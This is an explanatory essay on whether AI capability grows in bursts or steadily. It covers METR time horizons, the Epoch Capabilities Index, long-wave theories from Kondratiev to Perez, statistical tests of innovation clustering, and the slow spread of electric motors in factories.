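# Does AI capability advance in waves or by steady refinement?

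## What is being asked, and how AI capability is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do far more in 2026 than they could in 2012, when the current period of research began, and people who study technology disagree about how that happened. Some think capability (what an AI system can do, measured by its performance on tasks) advances through rare breakthroughs whose effects spread and then fade. Others think it advances through thousands of small improvements to methods, data and hardware, and that the famous breakthroughs are just the improvements people remember. A third group agrees with the first about breakthroughs but thinks they overlap, so that one begins to produce gains as the gains from another fade, and total capability rises smoothly.

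The disagreement matters for forecasting. If progress comes in waves, it could stall for years, or a new method could carry AI past human ability with little warning. If progress is steady, past rates are a decent guide to future ones.

### Three separate questions

"Does AI advance in waves?" combines several questions. One is whether new research methods appear in clusters with quiet years between them or at a fairly even rate. Another is whether measured capability, meaning the scores of the best models, rises in bursts. A third is whether economic effects such as output, wages and profits change suddenly. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another, but test scores may not have jumped when a famous invention appeared, and inventions may have mattered even if scores rose in a straight line.

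Bursts of ideas can produce a smooth rise in capability. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyse a simple model in which several technologies multiply one another's effects. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and their midpoints fall at even intervals. The product, they prove, keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last technology passes its midpoint. Someone who saw only the total would struggle to tell that separate inventions lay underneath. (They draw a pessimistic moral from this: if the inventions stop, so does the growth.)

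Steady improvement can also look like a series of jumps. If a lab improves its methods a little every week but releases a model twice a year, a chart of capability by release date will show steps.

Economic effects can change at a different pace from both. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one failed step spoils it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61%. A useless product would become useful to customers, although reliability per step had improved by only nine percentage points. Conversely, firms need time to retrain staff and rearrange their work, so a sudden gain in capability may raise economic output slowly.

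### A short record of deep learning

Nearly all the systems in this debate use deep learning. They are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training means repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

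The usual starting date is 2012, when AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The win persuaded much of the field that large networks running on graphics chips could beat hand-designed methods.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can process all the words of a training passage at once. This suited the available chips and made much larger training runs practical. Most later language models use the transformer.

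OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and provided evidence for the value of large-scale pretraining. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. A language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a sizeable part of the internet. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the word to be predicted. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code when given a few examples in its instructions, with no separate training for each task.

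In November 2022, OpenAI released such a model to the public as a chat assistant, ChatGPT. It had added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The scores reflected which answers people preferred. The underlying model was not much stronger than ones OpenAI already sold to programmers, but the number of people using it rose abruptly.

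In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the result. Even here "a breakthrough" is a loose description, because several related changes came within the same few months. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more compute to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026).

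Since 2025 the most visible change has been how long models can work unaided as agents. An agent is a model that developers give tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let pursue a goal over many steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had the same success rate on tasks that would take about twelve hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the abilities of public models in work relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

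### Jumps, trend breaks and S-curves

An invented example helps define the terms. Suppose the best score on some test starts at 1 and doubles every year. The table shows three possible histories of the score, which differ only after year 3. The number in brackets is the base-2 logarithm of the score, which counts doublings, so a score of 8 has a 3 beside it because it is three doublings above 1.

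| Year | Smooth exponential | Jump | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 2 | 4 (2) | 4 (2) | 4 (2) |
| 3 | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 8 (3) |
| 4 | 16 (4) | 32 (5) | 32 (5) |
| 5 | 32 (5) | 64 (6) | 128 (7) |
| 6 | 64 (6) | 128 (7) | 512 (9) |

On an ordinary scale, all three columns look like sudden take-offs. Even in the smooth column, 32 of the 63 points gained come in the final year, although the process has not changed. The three patterns are much easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where smooth exponential growth becomes a straight line that climbs one unit a year. A jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, after which the old pace may resume. In the table, the line shifts up by one unit and continues parallel to its old path. A trend break is a lasting change in the pace of progress, with or without a jump. In the table,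 the line starts to climb two units a year. If the logarithm of the score is y = a + bt, where t is time, a jump changes a and a trend break changes b.

The jump and the trend break give the same reading in year 4 and first differ in year 5. Telling them apart can take longer when the data are noisy and releases are irregular.

An S-curve is a path of improvement that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off near a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = 0. That midpoint is the inflection point, where the gains begin to shrink. Well below it, the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. From x = −4 to x = 0, the value multiplies by 2.6, 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9 over successive units, while the exponential e^x would multiply by 2.7 each time. So a few years of rapid growth are not enough to tell whether a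 ceiling lies ahead.

### The time horizon

The logistic function is also part of both main capability measures, but it has a different purpose there. It converts the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into an expected success rate.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases this measure on 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The shortest took a person a second or so, and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.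 Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR converted every result into a pass or a fail.

The last step fits a curve to those results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so p is σ(0), which is one half. METR knows t and whether the model passed or failed, and searches for the h and β that best fit those results.

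Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and β is 0.6 with base-2 logarithms. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so p = σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so p = σ(−1.2), or 23%. For 80% reliability, the task can be only about 12 minutes long, a fifth of the 60-minute horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

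The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method ignores how long the AI takes. Human time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors tend to move all models' horizons in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their chart more than any single point on it.

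The test also has a ceiling, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged. A revised version raised the number of tasks to 228, but few were long enough for Opus 4.6 to fail, so Cotra's 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the benchmark-based ones 33 and 41 times longer. Those benchmark horizons were converted from another index rather than measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a large gap would not be surprising, because Kwa and colleagues themselves found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

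### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure deals with tests becoming too easy as models improve. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, can only tell models apart when their scores aren't close to 0% or 100%. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GSM8K is now too easy to rank the best models, and every model from 2023 would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath.

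Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Models that have taken several benchmarks supply the links between them. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

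σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope. A steep slope means that scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of ability.

If a benchmark has difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model with ability 150 should score σ(2), or 88%, and one with ability 130 should score 12%. Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, which is why statisticians call ability a latent quantity. A computer starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them all together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer scores.

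All this assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, but they adopt the assumption because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. Some scores don't fit. For example, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

### Why the units are a choice

Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, and the choice is as arbitrary as the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave an easy benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. For its public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

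The choice of σ is more serious because the logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark count for as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the capability scale. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that this is true only by stipulation, because other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that switching to another reasonable curve would not change the overall pattern. The bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Lewis seems right that the data determine the order of the models much better than the size of the gaps between them.

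Measuring tasks in hours and minutes has a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. A model that crossed this range would appear to jump on METR's chart while improving only a little.

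The same progress can also look different on the two measures. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Linear growth in ECI points therefore corresponds to exponential growth in hours, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on which measure is charted. A sudden jump or sharp bend is better evidence than overall curvature because smoothly stretching the axis can't create or remove one, although changing the mix of test tasks can.

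## Long-wave theory and where AI would fall in it

The best-known theory of technological waves comes from economics. It proposes that economies move in long waves, cycles of roughly 40 to 60 years, which most of its advocates attribute to clusters of major innovations. They study prices, output and investment rather than what machines can do, so their work bears only indirectly on AI capability. But people who call AI "the next wave" are usually borrowing from this theory, so it is worth checking whether it holds up.

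### Kondratiev, Schumpeter and Mensch

Nikolai Kondratiev (also spelled Kondratieff), a Russian economist, made the first systematic search for long waves in the 1920s. According to *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023), he collected 25 time series covering 1780 to 1925, including prices, wages, interest rates, trade and industrial output, mostly from England, France and the United States. For 13 of them, he fitted a smooth trend, subtracted it, and took a nine-year moving average of the remainder to remove ordinary business cycles. The resulting curves seemed to rise and fall about every 50 years.

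Kondratiev dated the upswings from about 1790 to the 1810s, from the late 1840s to the early 1870s, and from the early 1890s to the First World War. In the output series, a downswing meant slower growth rather than shrinking production. He noticed that important inventions tended to appear during downswings and that firms applied them widely only in the next upswing. He thought inventions, like wars and gold discoveries, were products of the economy's internal rhythm rather than causes of the waves.

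Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, argued in *Business Cycles* (1939) that innovation is the main cause of these cycles. Few people can break with routine, he argued, but once one entrepreneur succeeds, many others imitate. Banks lend, prices rise and the new industry expands. Eventually the upheaval in costs and prices makes planning impossible, innovation pauses, and the economy settles at a higher level. Speculation and errors can turn the pause into a depression. Schumpeter tied his long waves to cotton, iron and steam (1787–1842), railways (1842–1897), and electricity and cars (from 1897). Within these waves he placed two shorter cycles, one of about 40 months and one of eight or nine years.

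The German economist Gerhard Mensch reversed part of this account in 1975. He argued that depressions trigger innovation, because firms neglect radical alternatives while they can make money from existing technology and turn to them only when profits fall. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, notes an apparent conflict with the economist Jacob Schmookler's finding that innovation follows growing demand. The two may be compatible, because Schmookler counted patents, which are mostly for small improvements, while Mensch counted radical innovations.

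In *As Time Goes By* (2001), a long-wave history of the modern economy, Christopher Freeman and Francisco Louçã relied on historical narrative because they found the statistical evidence unsatisfactory. They still thought that new technology repeatedly, though not at regular intervals, arrives before the laws, labour relations and habits that would suit it, and that growth suffers until those catch up. They took this idea from Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan economist whose version of long-wave theory is now the one people most often apply to AI.

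### Perez's five revolutions

Perez set out her full account in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She defines a technological revolution as a group of closely connected technologies that together transform the whole economy. It normally includes a cheap input that every industry uses, such as a fuel or a material, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper. She identifies five revolutions and dates each from an event that showed people at the time what had become possible.

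| Revolution | Opening event | Boom before the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1771: Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill | Canal mania, early 1790s |
| Steam and railways | 1829: trials of the *Rocket* locomotive | Railway mania, 1840s |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875: Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | Worldwide infrastructure boom, 1880s to early 1890s |
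| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908: Ford's Model T | Stock-market boom, 1920s |
| Computing and telecommunications | 1971: Intel's microprocessor | Internet boom, late 1990s |

Two kinds of investor, financial capital and production capital, drive the sequence. Financial capital consists of people and firms that hold wealth as money or paper assets and can move it quickly to wherever it might grow. Production capital consists of firms whose knowledge, staff and equipment tie them to making particular goods or services. Perez (2004), in *Finance and technical change*, calls them "different and complementary agents". Financiers are good at funding untested ideas, while producers are good at expanding what already works.

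A revolution begins with irruption, when new technologies appear in an economy that still runs on the old ones. Established industries are running out of profitable investments, so some of their money goes into the new technologies.

Their success leads to frenzy. Financial capital dominates, funds far more infrastructure than customers yet need, and drives up share prices until they bear little relation to profits. The new methods also spread to old industries in these years. Perez told CIO Insight, in *Talkin' 'bout Information Revolutions*, that the euphoria tends to create a bubble that "inevitably ends in a collapse".

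The collapse begins the turning point, which can last a couple of years or more than a decade. Recession and political anger push governments to restrain finance and build institutions that suit the new technology. If they succeed, the synergy phase follows, in which production capital takes the lead, the overbuilt infrastructure is already in place, and the gains reach most of society. Perez's main example of this golden age is the boom of 1945 to 1971, when mass production combined with suburbs and the welfare state.

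In maturity, markets fill up and further improvements bring smaller gains. Investors with idle money start to look for something new, and the next irruption can begin. Perez groups irruption and frenzy as the installation period, and synergy and maturity as the deployment period.

The gaps between Perez's opening events are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average 50 years but vary widely. Her theory requires only that the phases recur in the same order, which is a weaker claim than Kondratiev's and harder to test.

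### Why should innovations bunch together?

In *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, a review of Schumpeter's book, Kuznets (1940) argues that its central theory doesn't explain why quiet decades should separate one pioneer from the next. If bold entrepreneurs are rare and imitators common, many firms will follow each pioneer. But Kuznets asks why a genius whose first industry is now full of imitators wouldn't simply move on to another. Innovation would then be a continuous stream, which the imitators would enlarge without making it any less steady.

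Kuznets considered whether the theory could be repaired by assuming that the supply of inventions is itself uneven. He thought this plausible for inventions as large as steam power or electricity. But even then, the economy might have caused the delay between them, because engineers may have had little reason to work on electricity until they had exhausted the potential of steam.

His other complaints were about evidence. Kondratiev's series were mostly prices, or quantities measured at current prices, and wars had dominated their peaks. Nobody had shown a 50-year cycle in physical output or employment. Schumpeter relied largely on looking at charts. He found all three of his cycles in pig-iron consumption, but Kuznets looked at the same charts and saw no long wave in the British or German figures and two waves of about 20 years in the American ones.

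Dating the waves was also a problem. Railway building began before Schumpeter's railway wave. American railway mileage grew fastest in percentage terms before 1842, but the number of miles added each year peaked long after 1860. The starting date of a railway wave therefore depends on whether a historian looks for the first use, the fastest growth or the most construction. An AI wave could likewise reasonably be dated from AlexNet in 2012, ChatGPT in 2022 or some later year of mass adoption by businesses.

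### Do innovations cluster more than chance allows?

Random events look clustered. If major innovations arrived independently at an average of two a year, a century would contain about 14 years with none and five years with five or more. Historians could easily find golden ages and droughts in such a record. Statisticians call this pattern a Poisson process, and the variance of its yearly counts equals their mean. A higher variance, known as overdispersion, means the events bunch more than independent arrivals would.

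Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, applied this standard. They merged earlier researchers' lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given for it. The average rate of innovation had risen over time, so they let the expected count in year t, written μ, follow a curve:

log μ = a + bt + ct²

They then compared a Poisson model, in which the variance equals μ, with a negative binomial model, in which it can be larger:

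variance = μ + αμ²

If α is zero, the two models are the same. The data favoured the negative binomial model, so innovations do cluster. But tests found no regular period and no evidence that one busy year made the next more likely to be busy, so the clusters seem to come at random. *Breaking the waves* concludes that those who think such clusters drive long waves "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

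Silverberg also explains why earlier studies had found more. Some used tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution, which counts of rare events do not follow. Some divided history into periods that matched the supposed waves and then compared the averages, which risks selecting busy stretches that arose by chance. The lists are also unreliable. Critics objected that Mensch had drawn on a book about inventions never meant as a representative sample.

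Whether innovation comes in long waves is not entirely settled. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted sine waves to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The encyclopedia entry *Long Waves* describes a study by Metz of more than 15,000 innovations, in which clusters peaked in 1840, 1890, 1935 and 1986 and growth picked up about 18 years after each peak. Metz's peaks are strikingly evenly spaced, at 50, 45 and 51 years apart, but that is only three gaps. The five cycles in the earlier study are also weak evidence, because a set of five can match a good deal of noise and the data cover only about three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle.

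Long swings in output can occur without clusters of innovations. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrived at random, at a constant average rate, and each one spread as firms invested in new equipment. Output fluctuated strongly over periods of 40 to 60 years, though the swings were irregular. Slow adoption turned scattered inventions into long booms and slumps. An economic historian studying such an economy would probably find long waves and look for clusters of innovations to explain them.

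### The search for a cycle in growth

Kondratiev's method can produce waves from random data. Two consecutive nine-year averages share eight of their nine years, so even if the yearly figures are random noise, neighbouring averages have a correlation of 8/9, or 0.89. The smoothed line therefore rises and falls in long, convincing curves. Eugen Slutsky proved a general version of this in the 1920s while working under Kondratiev at a Moscow institute. The choice of trend also matters, because subtracting a flexible enough curve can leave a cycle of almost any length.

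Spectral analysis, a stricter method, splits a series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation belongs to each. In *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Korotayev and Tsirel (2010) used it on yearly growth from 1871 to 2007 in world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world economy produces. They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years, but in the original data it accounted for about 5% of the variation and was not statistically significant. Smoothing over the two world wars raised its share to at most 8%, but it was still not significant.

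Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced every value from 1914 to 1946 with an average. This made the long cycle stand out, but its p-value of 0.06 to 0.07 just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. They argued that a separate cycle of about 17 years was part of the long wave, since three of these cycles fit into one long one. Together, the two cycles had a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 and explained about a fifth of the variation.

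This is weak support. The researchers had to discard 33 of 137 years, including the Great Depression, which a theory of long booms and slumps ought to explain. The whole period covers fewer than three cycles. They also show that growth was faster in every upswing than in the adjacent downswings (for instance, 4.8% a year in 1947–73 against 3.1% in 1974–91). But almost any uneven series will alternate like this if the analyst draws the boundaries after seeing the data.

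Other methods give different results. Hecht reanalysed Kondratiev's figures and long British series from the Bank of England using a model that estimates the trend and the cycles together, which avoids the two-step procedure that Slutsky's result undermines. The model yielded a cycle of about 50 years. De Groot, Segers and Prins (2021), in *Disentangling the enigma of multi-structured economic cycles*, looked at growth in 25 rich countries and most often found cycles of 5–6 and 9–10 years. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, report that developing countries now generate the long wave in world growth, whereas the most advanced economies did so before. This is hard to reconcile with the view that clusters of new inventions drive the wave, unless the wave reflects the spread of older technology to poorer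 countries.

The fitted cycle did not help much with forecasting either. In 2010 Korotayev and Tsirel could not tell whether the financial crisis had begun a long downswing or had only interrupted an upswing that would resume in 2011–12 and peak in 2018–20.

The evidence is weak for a regular 50-year cycle but decent for irregular clusters of innovation. Perez's sequence of phases doesn't depend on a fixed period, so these tests neither refute nor confirm it. The theory rests on the five historical cases she used to build it.

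### A sixth revolution, or more of the fifth?

Perez thinks AI belongs to the computing revolution that began in 1971. Her main statement of this view is *What Is AI's Place in History?* (March 2024), which was still the newest piece under *Articles and Blogs* on her website in June 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, recalls that she gave him the same answer when he asked her some years ago.

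She distinguishes a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She says AI is a revolutionary technology because it will create and destroy whole industries. But it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and all three mechanise mental work. She treats chips and software as the first stage of a single technological revolution and the internet as the second, and AI may be the third.

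Perez's closest parallel for AI is plastics. Nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. They entered every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that exported natural materials, but they extended the existing revolution rather than starting another. Electricity is a more complicated parallel because it looked like a separate revolution in the late nineteenth century. But it needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables, so Perez counts it as one branch of the age of steel.

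AI's dependence on earlier computing technology doesn't rule it out as a new revolution, because every revolution depends on the last one. Cars needed steel and electric ignition, and microprocessors needed the electricity grid, but Perez counts both as the start of new revolutions. If AI is different, it must be because it lacks its own cheap input, its own infrastructure or its own family of related technologies. The evidence on these is mixed. Data centres full of specialised chips look like a new infrastructure, and reasoning that a firm can buy for pennies could become as universal an input as oil. But the companies that build and sell AI are largely those that already dominated computing.

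Perez leaves open whether AI belongs to the current technological revolution or the next. Some technologies blend into the revolution already under way, as plastics did, while others foreshadow the next, as early computers did in the 1950s. She suggests that a sixth revolution might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. Korotayev and Tsirel mention forecasts from 2004 and 2006 of a sixth wave centred on nanotechnology and biotechnology.

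*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also places AI in the computing era, as its fourth step after personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, but leaves open whether AI is a complete break. One of Makrehchi's tests is whether simple extrapolations continue to predict the performance of AI systems. This question is more useful for forecasting than whether AI belongs to the fifth or sixth wave, because we can infer very little about what AI will be able to do from the wave's number.

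The dates don't settle whether deep learning began a new long wave. If a sixth revolution began with AlexNet in 2012, it came 41 years after the microprocessor, well within the range of Perez's earlier gaps. But the average spacing of Metz's innovation clusters would put the next peak around 2035, so deep learning took off about halfway between two peaks. Mensch's theory that falling profits drive companies to innovate fits even less well. The transformer came from Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world, and later methods came from labs with more investors than they could accommodate.

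### The AI investment boom

The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026 looks a lot like frenzy, and several commentators have made the comparison. Some of their remarks are on the *in the press* page of Perez's website. For instance, David McMillan wrote on the investment site Seeking Alpha in March 2026 that the economic psychology Perez described applies to the current development of AI.

Heavy spending on data centres ahead of proven demand fits the frenzy phase in Carlota Perez's theory, but the AI boom is hard to place in her sequence. By her dates, the frenzy of the computing revolution ended with the internet crash of 2000, and deployment should have followed. She has since extended the turning point to include the crash of 2008. In a 2022 essay she gave six reasons why installation had lasted so long, chiefly the rise of China and the separation of global finance from the productive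 economy. An AI crash would be the third in a sequence that originally included only one.

The boom fits a sixth revolution better. In Perez's earlier cases, frenzy began roughly 9 to 16 years after the opening event, and 2025 is 13 years after AlexNet. But a sixth revolution would have begun before the computing revolution reached its golden age, which has no precedent in her scheme. Who is building AI also counts against a sixth revolution. In a young revolution, financiers typically back newcomers against established firms. Here the established firms are doing much of the building, although newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised vast sums.

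An investment boom is poor evidence of a technological wave, because investors can be wrong. The bubble that burst in 2008 centred on housing, which was not a technological revolution. Lü Peng, another commentator on the *in the press* page, warns that if AI never becomes useful enough, the bursting of the bubble would be an endpoint rather than a turning point. The years after a crash would be more informative than the boom. Railway use kept growing after the railway mania collapsed, and so did internet use after 2000. If businesses used more and more AI while AI shares fell, that would give some support to Perez's account, but also to any theory in which a useful technology keeps spreading after its early investors lose money.

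### Half-century waves and changes of method every few years

GPT-3 appeared three years after the transformer, and the first widely available reasoning model came about four years after that. At this pace, a 50-year wave would contain more than a dozen such changes. The period since AlexNet covers little more than a quarter of one wave, so the record of deep learning is too short to confirm or refute a half-century cycle.

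Perez's theory treats the transformer and reinforcement learning alike, as improvements within the computing revolution, much as better carburettors and gearboxes were improvements within the age of the car. A five-year stall in AI research between two methods would not contradict the theory, and neither would a sudden leap past human ability until its economic effects arrived. Schumpeter's 40-month cycle is close to the interval between new AI methods, but two or three intervals are too few to establish a link, and economists usually explain that cycle by the way firms build up and run down stocks of unsold goods.

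The theory is more useful for understanding how an economy absorbs AI. Silverberg reports that the rate of innovation predicts productivity growth well, but only 20 to 30 years later. If AI followed that pattern, the methods developed from 2012 to 2026 would have their main economic effect between the 2030s and the 2050s, however fast the models improved. A large economy-wide rise in productivity within a few years would be strong evidence that the lag doesn't apply to AI.

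Other observations could count against Perez in particular. If AI spread its gains widely with no crash and no major reform of finance or government, her turning point would look unnecessary. If computing, including AI, kept opening up new industries into the 2040s without slowing, it would have gone on for 70 years without reaching maturity, longer than any earlier revolution took to give way to the next. Her defenders could then say that AI had been the sixth revolution all along. To make the theory testable, they would have to decide, before they know how the boom ends, whether AI is part of the fifth revolution or is itself the sixth.

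## General-purpose technologies and the speed at which AI is spreading

Long-wave theorists expect decades to pass between an invention and its main economic effect. Other economists, who study general-purpose technologies, have tried to work out what firms do during those decades. These technologies are used in most industries, keep improving, and lead their users to invent more. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. The theory of general-purpose technologies doesn't require a regular cycle, so it could be right even if 50-year waves don't exist.

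### Inventions by users

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). By their criteria, a general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving for a long time. It also makes its users' own research more productive, so they invent things that would not have been worth inventing before.

This last criterion describes a feedback loop. When motors become cheaper and more reliable, a firm that makes sewing machines has more reason to design an electric one. If the electric machine sells, demand for motors rises, and motor manufacturers have more reason to improve them. Better motors then make more electric products worth designing. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say this loop separates general-purpose technologies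 from other useful ones because it offsets the diminishing returns to research.

The loop can also stall. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $6 million on a better motor, and a factory owner could spend $6 million on a building designed around it, with the two firms splitting any income equally. If both invested, they would bring in $20 million, and each would make a profit of $4 million. If only one invested, they would bring in $2 million, and the firm that invested would lose $5 million, so each may sensibly wait for the other.

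Even firms that trust each other may invest too little. If an improvement to the motor cost $6 million and brought in $10 million, the manufacturer would receive only $5 million and so wouldn't make it. Other factories would also benefit from the better motor, but the first customer has no reason to pay on their behalf. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that an economy of separate firms would struggle to exploit these technologies fully.

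### The electric motor in factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, and factories first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Yet by David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and electric light had reached about 3% of homes. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

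Replacing a factory's steam engine was easier than changing the layout built around it. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

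Many early motors simply took the engine's place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

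Unit drive removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so factory owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* why most firms waited until the 1920s to build such factories. An owner whose steam-powered plant still worked had little to gain from replacing it, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only around the First World War. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a chance to build new plants.

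The table sets the spread of electric motors beside Devine's indexes of manufacturing productivity, in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 12% to 15% in each decade between 1889 and 1919, then by 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half in the same decade. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than lucky inventions in a few trades.

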